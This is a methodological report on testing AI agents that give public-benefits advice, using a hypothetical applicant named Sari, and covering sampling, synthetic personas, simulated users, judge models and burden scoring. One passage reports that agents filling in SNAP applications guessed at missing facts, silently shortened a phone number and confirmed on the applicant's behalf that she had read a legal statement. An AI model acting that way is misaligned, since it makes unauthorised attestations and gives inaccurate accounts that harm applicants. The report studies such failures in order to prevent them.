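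If a circumstance affects a share *p* of people, a random sample of *n* cases has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. For a circumstance that affects one person in 1,000, that chance is about 21 percent with 230 cases. Raising it to 95 percent requires about 3,000 cases, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least ten such people requires about 15,700.

The chance that the 230 published scenarios of Public Benefits Bench include such a rare circumstance is probably lower than 21 percent, because Vals AI built the test around common problems.

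Suppose there are 200 circumstances, each affecting one person in 1,000, and that they occur independently. About 18 percent of people would then have at least one of them, but a random sample of 230 people would include only about 41 of the 200 circumstances. If the circumstances instead always occurred together in groups of four, only about 5 percent of people would have any. Sari's four unusual facts tend to go together, so the true share is presumably between these two figures.

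A handful of examples also gives only a rough estimate of how well an agent performs. If it passes three cases out of six, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 12 to 88 percent. Even six passes out of six are compatible with a true rate of 54 percent. With 30 passes out of 60, the interval narrows to between 37 and 63 percent, which is still wide but enough to rule out a high pass rate.

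### Where cases come from, and who is missing

The most detailed public source on SNAP cases is the quality-control file. Every month, states randomly sample households that receive SNAP. Auditors recheck their case files, interview them again and collect new evidence, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The public version gives each household's demographics, income, expenses and benefits, along with where any payment error occurred and what caused it.

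USDA, the federal department that oversees SNAP, describes how the sample for fiscal year 2024 shrank before publication:

- States sampled 55,268 households.
- The review did not apply to 2,518 of them, for reasons such as a pending appeal, a fraud investigation or a move out of the state.
- Auditors couldn't complete 6,332 reviews, because the household didn't cooperate, they couldn't find it, or something else went wrong.
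- They found 1,443 households ineligible or due no benefit, and the published file leaves these out.
- Another 84 had inconsistencies that nobody could resolve, which left 44,891.

Each of these exclusions could remove people with atypical circumstances. People may appeal because the rules fit them badly, and people without a stable address are hard to find for an interview.

The published file leaves out households that don't qualify for SNAP, so an agent that answered "yes" to everyone would get a perfect score on eligibility. The omission also lowers the error rates calculated from the file, which Chohlas-Wood found were generally a few percentage points below the official ones.

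This file excludes people whom the state refused. States draw a separate sample of households whose benefits they denied, ended or suspended. According to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, 17 percent of those decisions were inaccurate in fiscal year 2023. The overall error rate was 44.5 percent, but it also counts late or unclear notices and other procedural faults. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, puts the overall rate for fiscal year 2024 at 43.81 percent. An agency that wants to test its agent on wrongful denials should start with this sample, although it would not include Sari if she closed the chat before applying.

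The next table compares these two samples with other sources. Except in the quality-control rows, the entries are inferences from how each source is produced.

| Source | What it offers | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-control file of recipients | Errors that auditors have checked, with weights for estimating rates | People the state refused, and people who never applied |
| Quality-control sample of refusals | Inaccurate denials and faulty notices | People who gave up before a decision |
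| Appeals | The disputed rule and both sides' arguments | People without the time, confidence or help to appeal |
| Complaints | Early warning of new failures | People who don't know that the answer was wrong |
| Legal aid notes | Full stories, including facts that no form asks for | People who never found a lawyer |
| Online forums | Questions in people's own words, often before they apply | People who are offline or afraid to post |
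| Household surveys | People who never applied, and an estimate of how many there are | Circumstances that the survey doesn't ask about |
| Interviews with people who gave up | Where and why they stopped | Anyone the interviewer can't find |

Different sources have different gaps, so several small sources should be more useful than one large one. The quality-control file has enough households to include about 45 people with a typical one-in-1,000 circumstance. But it records nothing that would show that Sari has only one name, while a legal aid lawyer might have written a page about that.

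Gosciak and colleagues drafted 770 questions from errors in the quality-control data, with help from GPT-4, and drew the questions for their caseworker experiment from that set. In 25 of the 770, the correct answer depended on a combination of the client's characteristics. The caseworkers said only about half of the questions they saw reflected day-to-day situations with clients. One likely reason is that auditors check people who already receive SNAP, while nonprofit caseworkers help people who are still trying to get it.

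An agency could also search its own agent's conversations, but these contain only what the applicant thought to mention. If Sari asks only about asylum seekers, for example, the transcript won't include her nephew. Chohlas-Wood makes a similar assumption in a simulation of AI that checks case files for mistakes, where the AI can catch wages that a caseworker copied wrongly from a pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed.

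People who never applied are harder to find, but the Pennsylvania trial used Medicaid records to identify them. An agency with access to similar records could interview a random sample of non-applicants.

### Using real cases without exposing people

A rare combination of facts can identify someone even after the agency has removed their name. For example, a neighbour who read about a delivery worker with only one name, a pending asylum claim and a nine-year-old nephew would know who it was.

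Exposing benefit data could do serious harm. Federal law generally bars agencies from using the data for other purposes, but Florida Health Justice Project's *Medicaid and SNAP Data Sharing* (2025) warns advocates that they can no longer confidently promise that immigration enforcement will never see it. The document advises families not to give the immigration status of members who aren't seeking benefits for themselves. A test library that collected these relatives' statuses from case notes would undermine that advice.

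One safer method is to keep the facts that determine the answer and change the rest. Sari's nephew could become an 11-year-old niece, and the delivery apps could become cleaning jobs, without changing which rules apply. Making the child 18 would change the answer because SNAP's parental control rule would no longer apply, so someone who knows the rules has to check each rewritten case. The library shouldn't include real names, since an invented single name tests the same thing.

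### Why complaints can't give a failure rate

An agency needs different samples to find failures and to estimate how common they are. To find failures, it should look where it expects the most trouble, and complaints are a good place to start. To estimate the failure rate, it needs to know how likely each case was to be included in the sample.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong, a failure rate of 3 percent. If 20 percent of the people it failed complain, and 1 percent of everyone else, the agency receives 157 complaints, and the agent was wrong in 60 of them, or 38 percent. Collecting complaints for another year would give the agency a more precise estimate of that 38 percent, but would not bring it closer to the actual failure rate of 3 percent.

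Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They used a set of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true average was known. They gave rejected responses about twice the chance of being sampled as the others, but calculated the average as if the sample were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the confidence intervals missed the true average far more often than they should have.

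Complaints can also understate how often an agent fails. People who wrongly believe they don't qualify have no reason to complain, so an agent that confidently turns eligible people away might receive very few complaints.

An agency should keep two sets of cases. One is a sample in which each case had a known chance of being selected, which the agency uses to report error rates. The other is a growing collection of difficult cases from complaints, lawyers and staff, which it uses to find and fix faults. The pass rate on the difficult cases can help compare two versions of an agent, but it doesn't estimate how often applicants get wrong answers.

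### Testing more atypical people than their share

An agency can make people with atypical circumstances a larger share of the sample than of the population without biasing the overall rate, as long as it chooses the proportions itself. In this method, called stratified sampling, the agency divides cases into groups, decides how many to draw from each, and weights the results by each group's real share of the population.

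Suppose 10 percent of applicants have atypical circumstances, and an agent passes 60 percent of their cases but 95 percent of everyone else's. The agency can afford 1,000 tests. The standard error, which is roughly how far a result typically falls from the truth, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a group with pass rate *p* and *n* tests. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for three designs:

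| | 100 atypical, 900 others | 500 of each | 900 atypical, 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical applicants | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Other applicants | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Overall, after reweighting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The first column matches the applicants' real proportions. An even split cuts the error for atypical applicants by more than half and barely changes the overall error. (A random sample, in which the number of atypical applicants could vary, would also have an overall error of about 0.9.) Sampling 900 atypical cases reduces their error only a little further and more than doubles the overall error, because the agency then knows too little about the other 90 percent of applicants.

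An agency must reweight its results to get the true overall pass rate, which is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 95, or 91.5 percent. Simply averaging the 1,000 results from the even split would give 77.5 percent.

SNAP's quality-control sample involves the same kind of trade-off. In fiscal year 2023, the file contained 867 households from California and 291 from much less populous Wyoming, so that each state had enough for its own estimate. This makes national estimates less precise. *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Monkovic and Ward, 2025) reports that standard errors for estimated numbers of households nationally are on average 1.66 times those from a simple random sample of the same size. The file's 43,776 households are therefore about as informative for those estimates as 15,900 households chosen at random.

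The method works only if the agency can tell who is atypical before it draws the sample. It could use existing records to identify people with placeholders in their names, several employers or a child with a different surname. The agency will still put some people in the wrong group. They remain in the sample with the correct weight, so the overall rate is right, but the result for atypical applicants covers only those the agency could identify from its records.

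### Borrowing information from similar groups

Even 500 atypical cases come to only two or three for each of 200 circumstances. Testers can make such small numbers more useful by pooling, which means adjusting each group's result towards the average for similar groups. Kawano and colleagues build on a standard model from survey statistics in which the adjusted pass rate is

γ*z* + (1 − γ)*m*, where γ = σ²/(σ² + *d*)

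Here *z* is the group's own result and *m* is the result the model predicts from similar groups, in the simplest case their average. The variance *d* measures how much *z* could be off by chance, and σ² measures how much true pass rates vary between groups. When a group has few tests, *d* is large, γ is close to zero, and the estimate relies mostly on the other groups.

Suppose the agent passes three of six cases about people with a single name and averages 70 percent on other unusual names. If true pass rates typically differ between such groups by about 10 points, then γ, the weight given to the group's own pass rate, is about 0.19 and the adjusted estimate is 66 percent. If the agent passed 30 of 60 cases, γ would be 0.71 and the estimate would be 56 percent.

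Kawano and colleagues tested their versions of this method on a benchmark and on human-rated chatbot conversations. They knew every outcome in both, so they could check the estimates against the true values. Pooling gave more accurate estimates than treating each group separately. One version also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which would let an agency group cases involving single names with those involving double surnames before comparing them with income problems.

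Pooling is particularly risky for people with atypical circumstances. If an agent fails most people with a single name, a pooled estimate of 66 percent makes it look fairly normal. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's assumptions matter most in small groups, whose estimates borrow the most from other groups' data. An agency should therefore publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate. If it can write more cases, it should treat three failures out of six as a reason to run 60 more tests rather than rely on pooling.

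### Combining attributes

Some failures appear only when several facts occur together. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for bias in ten language models. They took existing test items that mention one characteristic, such as "female employee", and added others, as in "older female employee", leaving the rest of each item unchanged. This gave 479,066 new items, each paired with its original.

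Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, even where the average score hardly moved. The models' rankings also changed with the combination of characteristics. Testers should therefore compare answers case by case instead of relying on averages. The items test whether models recognise or produce biased text, so they don't show how often combinations cause mistakes about benefits.

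Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and including the 50 states multiplies that by 50. Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how fair automated systems remain over time, notes that 12 cases can cover every pair for ten such attributes.

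Four cases are enough for three attributes:

| Test case | Has only one name | Cares for a relative's child | Income changes weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of answers. But Sari, who would have "yes" in all three columns, is not in the table. If an agent handles each pair of her circumstances correctly and fails only when all three occur together, this test will miss the failure. Testers can instead cover every group of three, which still takes far fewer than 1,024 cases for ten attributes. They should also add by hand any larger combination that a caseworker has seen.

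The guarantee also depends on how testers define the attributes. If the first column were "has an unusual name", a hyphenated surname would satisfy it, and the agent might never be tested on a person who has only one name. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about test coverage in general and judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

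### Which combinations are impossible?

Mechanically combining attributes also produces people who can't exist, such as a five-year-old with three grandchildren. Testers have to remove these cases because they have no right answer. If a removed case was the only one that contained a possible pair of attributes, testers have to add a new case with that pair. In the table above, removing case 4 would leave no test of a person with one name who cares for a relative's child.

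Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reject implausible or contradictory items. Two experts then checked a tenth of the remaining items and approved 93.5 percent of them. This is sensible for their purpose, but a plausibility filter is risky when the aim is to find atypical people. A passport with no given name or an adult without a birthday looks like a mistake, and a model that rejects such a person as implausible may be making the error that the test should catch.

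It is safer to delete only cases that are logically or legally impossible. Cases that merely look odd should go to someone who knows the programme, along with the reason the filter flagged them. Checking rejected cases matters more here than checking accepted ones, because a wrongly rejected case is left out of the test.

### Synthetic applicants

A persona is a written description of an invented person that a language model can play in a test. Developers can now generate huge numbers of personas, but many collections are designed to resemble the population. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a collection of a million invented Americans whose ages, education, occupations and locations follow real statistics. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) similarly draws personas from census data, so that combinations of characteristics are as common among them as in reality.

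A collection of personas generated from population statistics is good for estimating how an average applicant would fare. A million personas should also include about 1,000 with any given one-in-1,000 circumstance, but only if the statistics record that circumstance. Data on age and occupation, for example, won't produce a persona whose work permit lists their first name as "FNU" (first name unknown).

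In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that rare users often cause the most important failures, and that a collection of personas designed to match the population can easily leave them out. They therefore aim to cover the range of users instead. Given a setting and a few dimensions on which people differ, their generator first sets where each persona falls on those dimensions, then fills in the details of each life. To improve the generator, they had a language model rewrite its code over 500 rounds and kept the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires.

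On ten new questionnaires, the best generator scored 0.82 for coverage of the possible answers. Personas that matched US statistics scored 0.73, and personas from a generator that another model had modified to increase diversity scored 0.65. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken a personality test. Their personas covered 62.9 percent of the human range, a clear improvement on the 51.5 percent covered by personas matched to US statistics, but still missed more than a third of it.

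Three language models judged between 93 and 99 percent of the personas realistic. This supports the realism of their traits and opinions, which are what the study measured, but it doesn't show that a generator can produce legally consistent households. Someone also has to tell the generator which dimensions to vary. It can produce people who range from cautious to reckless if given that dimension, but it won't vary the number of names on a passport unless someone specifies it.

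Paglieri and colleagues point out that a collection with full coverage can later be resampled to match any population, but this requires knowing how common each circumstance is in that population. For most rare circumstances this isn't known, so an agency would have to estimate it from surveys or case files before it could report a rate.

Other projects focus on how people write. *PersonaFactory* (2026) has 743,010 personas from 177 countries, of whom about two-fifths leave out punctuation at the end of a message and almost a quarter type entirely in lower case. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from real social media posts and reports that their opinions match surveys better than those of personas built with earlier methods. Both could make test conversations more realistic.

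For benefits, keeping the facts separate from the voice would probably work best. Experts or coded rules would fix Sari's household, income and status, which determine the reference answer, and a persona would supply her vocabulary, patience and spelling. The persona must not add facts, because an invented husband who shares her meals, for example, may make the reference answer wrong.

### Circumstances nobody has listed

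All of these methods need a list of circumstances, and the most damaging omissions may be circumstances nobody thought of. Testers can extend the list by going through the form and identifying the assumption behind each question. Two name boxes rely on everyone having two names, a box for monthly income on one month being much like the next, and a postal address on everyone having a place to receive letters. For each assumption, testers can write at least one case in which it is false. Robodebt's designers could have found their mistake this way, by asking what happens to someone who works for half the year.

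The agency's records may contain other clues to unusual cases. Staff who can't fit someone into a form tend to choose "other", type a placeholder, write a long note or override the software. Reading 100 files with these signs is likely to turn up more new circumstances than reading 100 ordinary files, though none of the signs proves that a case is unusual.

Testers can also judge roughly when to stop looking. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the number of kinds seen exactly once can be used to estimate how much remains unseen. If a tester reads 200 randomly chosen legal aid notes, each about one circumstance, and 30 circumstances appear only once, the chance that the next note describes a new one is about 30 in 200, or 15 percent, so it is worth reading more. If only two appeared once, the chance would be about 1 percent, and the tester should probably move to another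 source.

The estimate applies only to people who could have appeared in those notes. A tester could read every legal aid file in the state and still miss people who were too frightened to ask a lawyer. An agency could pay community groups, interpreters and food bank staff, who meet some of those people, to describe the situations its forms don't allow for, without asking for anyone's name.

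## How should an AI agent be tested and scored on them?

Besides a collection of unusual cases, testers need the right answer to each case, a way to present it to the agent, and a scoring method that accounts for the burden the process placed on the applicant. Researchers had worked out much of this for simpler software before agencies began to use AI agents.

### An audit of Pennsylvania's screening tool

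Many agencies offer online screening tools, short questionnaires that predict whether someone qualifies before they fill in a full application. A wrong "no" from a screening tool leaves no record, just like a wrong "no" from an agent. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, devised a way to check such tools without seeing their code, and tried it on one of them, Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website:

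1. They generated 68,983 test households, mostly from census survey records of Pennsylvania families.
2. A script typed each household into the website and saved its predictions for five benefits.
3. A researcher trained in law and computer science translated the eligibility rules into a program, which produced the reference answers.
4. They compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the conflicts.

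They found errors in all five benefits:

| Benefit | What the website got wrong |
|---|---|
| Child care subsidy | It rejected every household, although at least 3,198 qualified |
| School meals | It approved 939 households that didn't qualify, including one with an income of $828,500, and missed 16 with foster children |
| SNAP | It counted the wages of schoolchildren, which the rules ignore |
| Cash assistance | It rejected grandparents raising grandchildren, who can qualify whatever their own income |
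| Health coverage | It sent people over 65 to the wrong programme |

A grandmother who got the wrong answer about cash assistance could not have known that other grandparents were getting it too. Escher and Banovic could see which rule the website had wrong because they had results for thousands of households. Sari might well have run into the same error, since she is also raising a relative's child.

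The audit covered one website in 2019, so it doesn't show how accurate screening tools are in general. Its households were also designed to be realistic, so few had rare circumstances. Only 16 of nearly 69,000 exposed the problem with foster children.

### When the system talks and acts

A screening tool asks everyone the same questions and gives the same answer to the same entries, but an agent chooses its own questions, interprets replies in people's own words, and may handle the same case differently the next time. Testers therefore have to run each case several times. If an agent handles Sari's case correctly nine times in ten, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, and five runs have a 59 percent chance.

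Testers also have to check what the agent did, because a sensible conversation can end in a badly completed form. For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, the company Propel asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork to fill in the California and Florida applications for an invented woman who lived alone and had no income, and told them not to submit anything.

Both agents found the right website and entered most of her details correctly. But when they lacked a fact, they usually guessed. ChatGPT wrote that she had no Social Security number, and Claude wrote that she had applied for one. Her phone number had too many digits, and both agents cut it short without asking, although Claude had noticed the mistake. Both ticked a box to confirm that she had read a legal statement. Claude did notice, as a good caseworker would, that her bank statement didn't match the balance on the form.

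This was an exploratory test of one simple household, and newer agents may do better, but it shows what to look for. Testers can give the agent a working copy of the form that isn't sent to the agency, then compare every field with the facts of the case. A guess should count as a failure even if it happens to be right, because an agent that guesses will get the entry wrong for someone less typical. In Sari's case, testers should check the first-name field. The agent should ask her what to enter or follow the agency's convention for single names, rather than invent a first name.

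### Changing one fact at a time

Some of the most informative tests use two nearly identical cases. Testers change a fact that shouldn't matter and expect the same result, or change one that should matter and expect the result to change in a particular way.

Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* includes a pair of questions about whether someone who lost their job two months ago and has $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP. The savings rule it out in Texas but generally don't in California. A model that answers "yes" to both questions gets half marks if testers score them separately, even though its answer doesn't depend on the state. Testers should give credit only when both answers are right.

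Take the earlier example, in which Sari's income is 150 percent of the poverty line and her nephew passes her state's limit of 185 percent. Four changes to her case would make useful pairs:

| Change to the case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The nephew becomes a niece | Nothing changes |
| All of Sari's records show the same first and last name | The same people qualify, and the agent has no reason to query her name |
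| The nephew also has a pending asylum claim | Nobody in the household qualifies |
| They live in a state that kept the 130 percent limit | The nephew no longer passes the income limit |

A test needs pairs of cases in which the agent's response should stay the same and pairs in which it should change. An agent that refuses everybody would pass all of the first kind because its response never changes, and an agent that reacts to every detail would pass many of the second.

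The second row also measures the burden of having only one name, which shows up if the agent asks Sari for an extra document but doesn't ask the woman with matching records. Because agents vary from run to run, testers should repeat both versions. If the agent asked for the document in 9 of 20 runs for Sari and 2 of 20 for the other woman, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time.

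### Can a language model play Sari?

Running thousands of test conversations with people would take a long time, so testers often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the applicant. Several recent comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users make an agent's job too easy.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the largest comparison of real and simulated customers. It used 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for a shop and an airline. In the study, 451 people played the customer, and 31 simulated users did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and the highest rate was 77.8 percent.

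The simulated customers were more polite and forthcoming than people were. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages contained polite phrases and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. If a simulated Sari mentions her nephew in her first message, the test no longer includes the main difficulty of her case.

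Simulated users also know too much. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had contradicted something the user believed, and had a version of GPT-6 write the user's next message. The table shows how often the user disputed what the assistant had said:

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant was right to disagree | 19% | 21% |
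| The assistant was wrong to disagree | 24% | 49% |

Real users objected nearly as often when the assistant was right as when it was wrong, probably because they couldn't tell the difference. A language model judged who was right, so these categories are approximate. The model simulating users could often distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If an agent wrongly told a simulated Sari that she needed guardianship papers, the model playing her might correct it, and the test would record a success even though the real Sari would go looking for the papers.

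When Huang told the simulated user to rely only on what the real user had shown, the effect of the assistant being wrong fell from 41 to 31 percentage points. Two Claude models responded to disagreement itself much as people did, but objected far more often overall.

The most serious defect of simulated users for research on burden is that they don't give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in each conversation, a model wrote what the customer might say next. It predicted the mood of eventual buyers quite well. Among customers who didn't buy, 25 percent of the real messages showed resistance, but only 14 percent of the simulated ones did. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly made it misjudge the buyers instead. The size of the error may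 differ for someone like Sari, who wants the benefit, than for someone avoiding a salesperson. Still, a test with simulated users can't estimate how many applicants will abandon a long form.

The model that plays the customer also affects an agent's score. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent. An agency that compares two agents should therefore test both with the same customer model, and ideally repeat the comparison with others.

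Simulated users are still useful for quickly finding faults and comparing versions of an agent. For Sari's case, testers should fix her facts, tell the model playing her to mention her nephew only if the agent asks about her household, and give it no information about the rules. As Zhou and colleagues advise, they can then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the same agent still performs best. It would be worth paying people with atypical circumstances, such as a single name or irregular pay, to take part, since they know which answers a form won't accept. None of these comparisons involved benefits, so the gap between simulated and real users could be larger or smaller there.

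### Who grades the answers?

A program can check form fields and count document requests, but it can't easily detect whether a paragraph of advice would mislead someone. Testers often give that job to another language model, known as a judge.

Judges are fairly reliable when the difference in quality is large. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a judge scored pairs of simulated conversations for realism, and people picked the better one in each pair. They agreed with the judge 97.4 percent of the time when its scores differed by at least three points, but only 80.5 percent when the scores differed by one. Experts agreed with the judge in Public Benefits Bench at about that lower rate. A judge can therefore tell a good agent from a bad one more easily than it can rank two good ones.

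Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence. Huang's judge agreed reasonably well with a second model about which users were objecting, but it found only about 45 percent of the disagreements in a public set of conversations that people had labelled. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent and pass the answer that harms Sari.

Experts should therefore regrade a sample, with extra cases from unusual households. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) offers an example to follow. People checked 500 of the judge's decisions on each measure, and their agreement with the judge was at least 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

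Applicants are the best judges of how hard the process was, but they can't replace the experts on eligibility, which has to be decided by the rules. In the τ-bench study, people rated 71 percent of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and a third of those that passed as partly or wholly unsuccessful. A shopper usually knows whether an exchange went through, but if an agent politely but wrongly tells an applicant that they don't qualify, the applicant may leave satisfied.

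Staff opinions have a similar limit. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial in Colorado of a tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, and the questions were better than those in old case files. But colleagues who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well and as quickly. Without that control group, the agency would have had good reason to think the tool worked. When an agent advises staff, testers should also grade what the staff member finally does, as Gosciak and colleagues did with caseworkers' answers about SNAP.

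### When the right answer is uncertain

Sometimes the reference answer is uncertain because the system never collected a relevant fact. Pennsylvania's website didn't collect all the expenses that SNAP lets people deduct from their income, so Escher and Banovic coded the rules twice, once too strictly and once too generously. The website approved 21,071 households for SNAP, compared with 21,568 under the strict version and 26,945 under the generous one. It therefore missed between 2 and 22 percent of eligible households.

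In other cases the law is unclear even though the facts are known. Suppose Sari shares a flat with a friend and they cook together three nights a week. Two experts might disagree about whether that is often enough to make them one SNAP household. Magesh and colleagues note that decisions on benefits can depend more on which official handles the case than on its facts, so one official's opinion is a poor reference answer.

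A better method is to have several experts answer separately before they compare their answers. If they still disagree, the reference answer should list every defensible position. The agent passes if it explains that the question is open, asks for facts that might settle it, and tells Sari that she can file now to protect her application date. It fails if it confidently picks one side.

Reference answers also go out of date. When Escher and Banovic ran their audit in September 2019, Pennsylvania's manual still described a cash benefit that had ended on 1 August. The first part of Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives the federal limit on savings as $2,750 for most households, and a later Propel article gives it as $3,000. Each reference answer should include its date, state and legal source, so that testers know which answers to check when a rule changes.

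### Measuring the burden

Two agents can reach the same correct decision but put an applicant through very different experiences, so each of the three costs needs its own measure.

To measure learning costs, testers can ask people after the conversation who in their household can get the benefit, what they have to send, and what happens next. Sari may come away with the wrong idea even if the transcript contains every relevant fact. Propel has used a judge to check whether answers are simple enough for someone with a sixth-grade reading level. That is an easy first check, although people can also misunderstand short words.

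Compliance costs are easier to log. Testers can count minutes spent, questions answered, documents requested and repeat contacts, and should also record which of these the rules required. Paired cases can also show whether a question affects the result. When people asked about cash assistance, Pennsylvania's website included a question about whether each woman, and each girl over nine, had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic changed the answer to "no" for the 9,074 households with a "yes" and resubmitted them. No prediction changed, although answering the question had taken people's time and some of their dignity.

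Testers have to ask people about psychological costs. Public administration researchers developed a short scale with about 3,800 SNAP users. It has one question for each cost: how difficult it was to find information, how difficult the paperwork, documents and interviews were, and how frustrated the person felt. A single question about the overall experience gives similar results (correlation 0.76) and is useful when space is short. The questions work best when they refer to something the person has just done, because people predict their reactions to hassles poorly. For the same reason, a simulated user's answers would mean very little. Testers also need to ask people who gave up.

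Some tests combine accuracy and burden in one number. BeNYfits, which Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, covers 82 benefits and other programmes in New York City. An agent questions a simulated user and decides which programmes someone in the household qualifies for. Its score is

100 × F1 / (1 + *T*/100)

Here *T* is the average number of questions. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, and falls whenever the agent misses a programme the household qualifies for or wrongly approves one. The penalty for long conversations is mild, since an average of 20 questions reduces the score by a sixth.

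The best agent first had a model turn the rules into code, then asked only for facts the code needed. It had an F1 of 0.556 and asked 16.5 questions on average, which gave it a score of 47.7 after the penalty for questions. The same models, which date from 2024, scored at most 34.1 with ordinary prompting. Tossing a coin for each programme without asking anything scored 36.3. This was higher than every ordinary agent's score partly because it avoided the penalty for questions, but those agents also weren't very accurate.

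Some of the errors would have affected Sari. The ordinary agents often asked only about the user, despite instructions to consider everyone in the family. The agent that used a program couldn't recover when someone replied "I don't know".

Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all questions alike. The following invented transcripts show why this matters. Both end with SNAP for Sari's nephew and not for her, so both have an F1 of 1:

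| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 9 | 6 |
| Documents requested | 3 | 5 |
| Documents the rules didn't require | 0 | 2 |
| Repeat contacts | 0 | 2 |
| Sari's time | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Correct answers about what happens next | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 5 |
| BeNYfits score | 91.7 | 94.3 |

Agent B gets a higher BeNYfits score than Agent A, even though it asked Sari for guardianship papers and proof of a first name. She spent an afternoon trying to get them before a caseworker waived both. Agent A asked three more questions than Agent B, including whether her documents all showed the same name.

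An agency could weight each document and contact to combine them into one score, but it would have to decide how many minutes on hold are as bad as one frightening question about immigration. Publishing the measures separately is simpler. Testers should compare burdens only between agents that reach the right result on the same cases, because an agent that wrongly turned Sari away after one question would have the lowest burden of all.

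### Grading errors by the harm they do

As with the criteria for Sari's answer, agents with equal scores can do very different amounts of harm. An agent that tells 10 eligible people they don't qualify does far more damage than one that tells 10 ineligible people they might, who each lose perhaps an hour on a form.

In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP, and judged the answers partly by what a reader would do next. GPT-3.5 replied that the savings "may make you ineligible", because the programme has asset limits. This is literally true, but 37 states and Washington, DC, don't apply a limit to most applicants, so the answer would have led many eligible readers to give up for no reason. Models from mid-2024 mentioned, often vaguely, that some states had dropped the limit. The best models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude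 Opus 4, explained that the answer depends on the state and listed the 13 that still had limits. Some also gave Nebraska's limit as $25,000, which is high enough for this person to qualify.

Over about 18 months, the usual message changed from "probably not" to "quite possibly". One question isn't enough to judge how good these models were in general, but a test that checked only for false statements would have missed most of the improvement.

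Wrongly telling someone they qualify can harm them. If an agent listed Sari as an applicant for herself, she would be certifying a claim she isn't entitled to make, and the immigration service might see it. Testers should therefore decide how serious each error would be in each case before they see any results, ideally with legal aid lawyers and people who have applied.

### Results for each group

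Seshadri and colleagues had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 45 percent of conversations with Americans. The rate was 51 percent for white speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among the Black speakers aged 55 or older, a group of only 22 people, it was 33 percent. Simulated users also predicted the agent's success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test without real people would have understated the problem.

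An agency can require a minimum pass rate in every group, such as 75 percent, before it releases an agent. Good results for salaried citizens then can't make up for failures with people like Sari. But a group can fall below the minimum by chance. If an agent truly passes 80 percent of cases in each of 20 groups, and testers run 30 cases per group, the lowest result will typically be about 67 percent. Testers should test the lowest-scoring groups again with new cases before they conclude that the agent has a problem. If the results are still low, the problem is probably real.

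### Testing again after every change

A good result applies to one version of the agent, working under one set of rules. In Propel's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the question about savings in Texas that the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had passed, though both scored 80 percent over the full set of 25. An agency should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the form, and also on a schedule, because a supplier may update a model without announcing it. Escher and Banovic recommend rerunning their audit at intervals, particularly after the government publishes new poverty guidelines each year.

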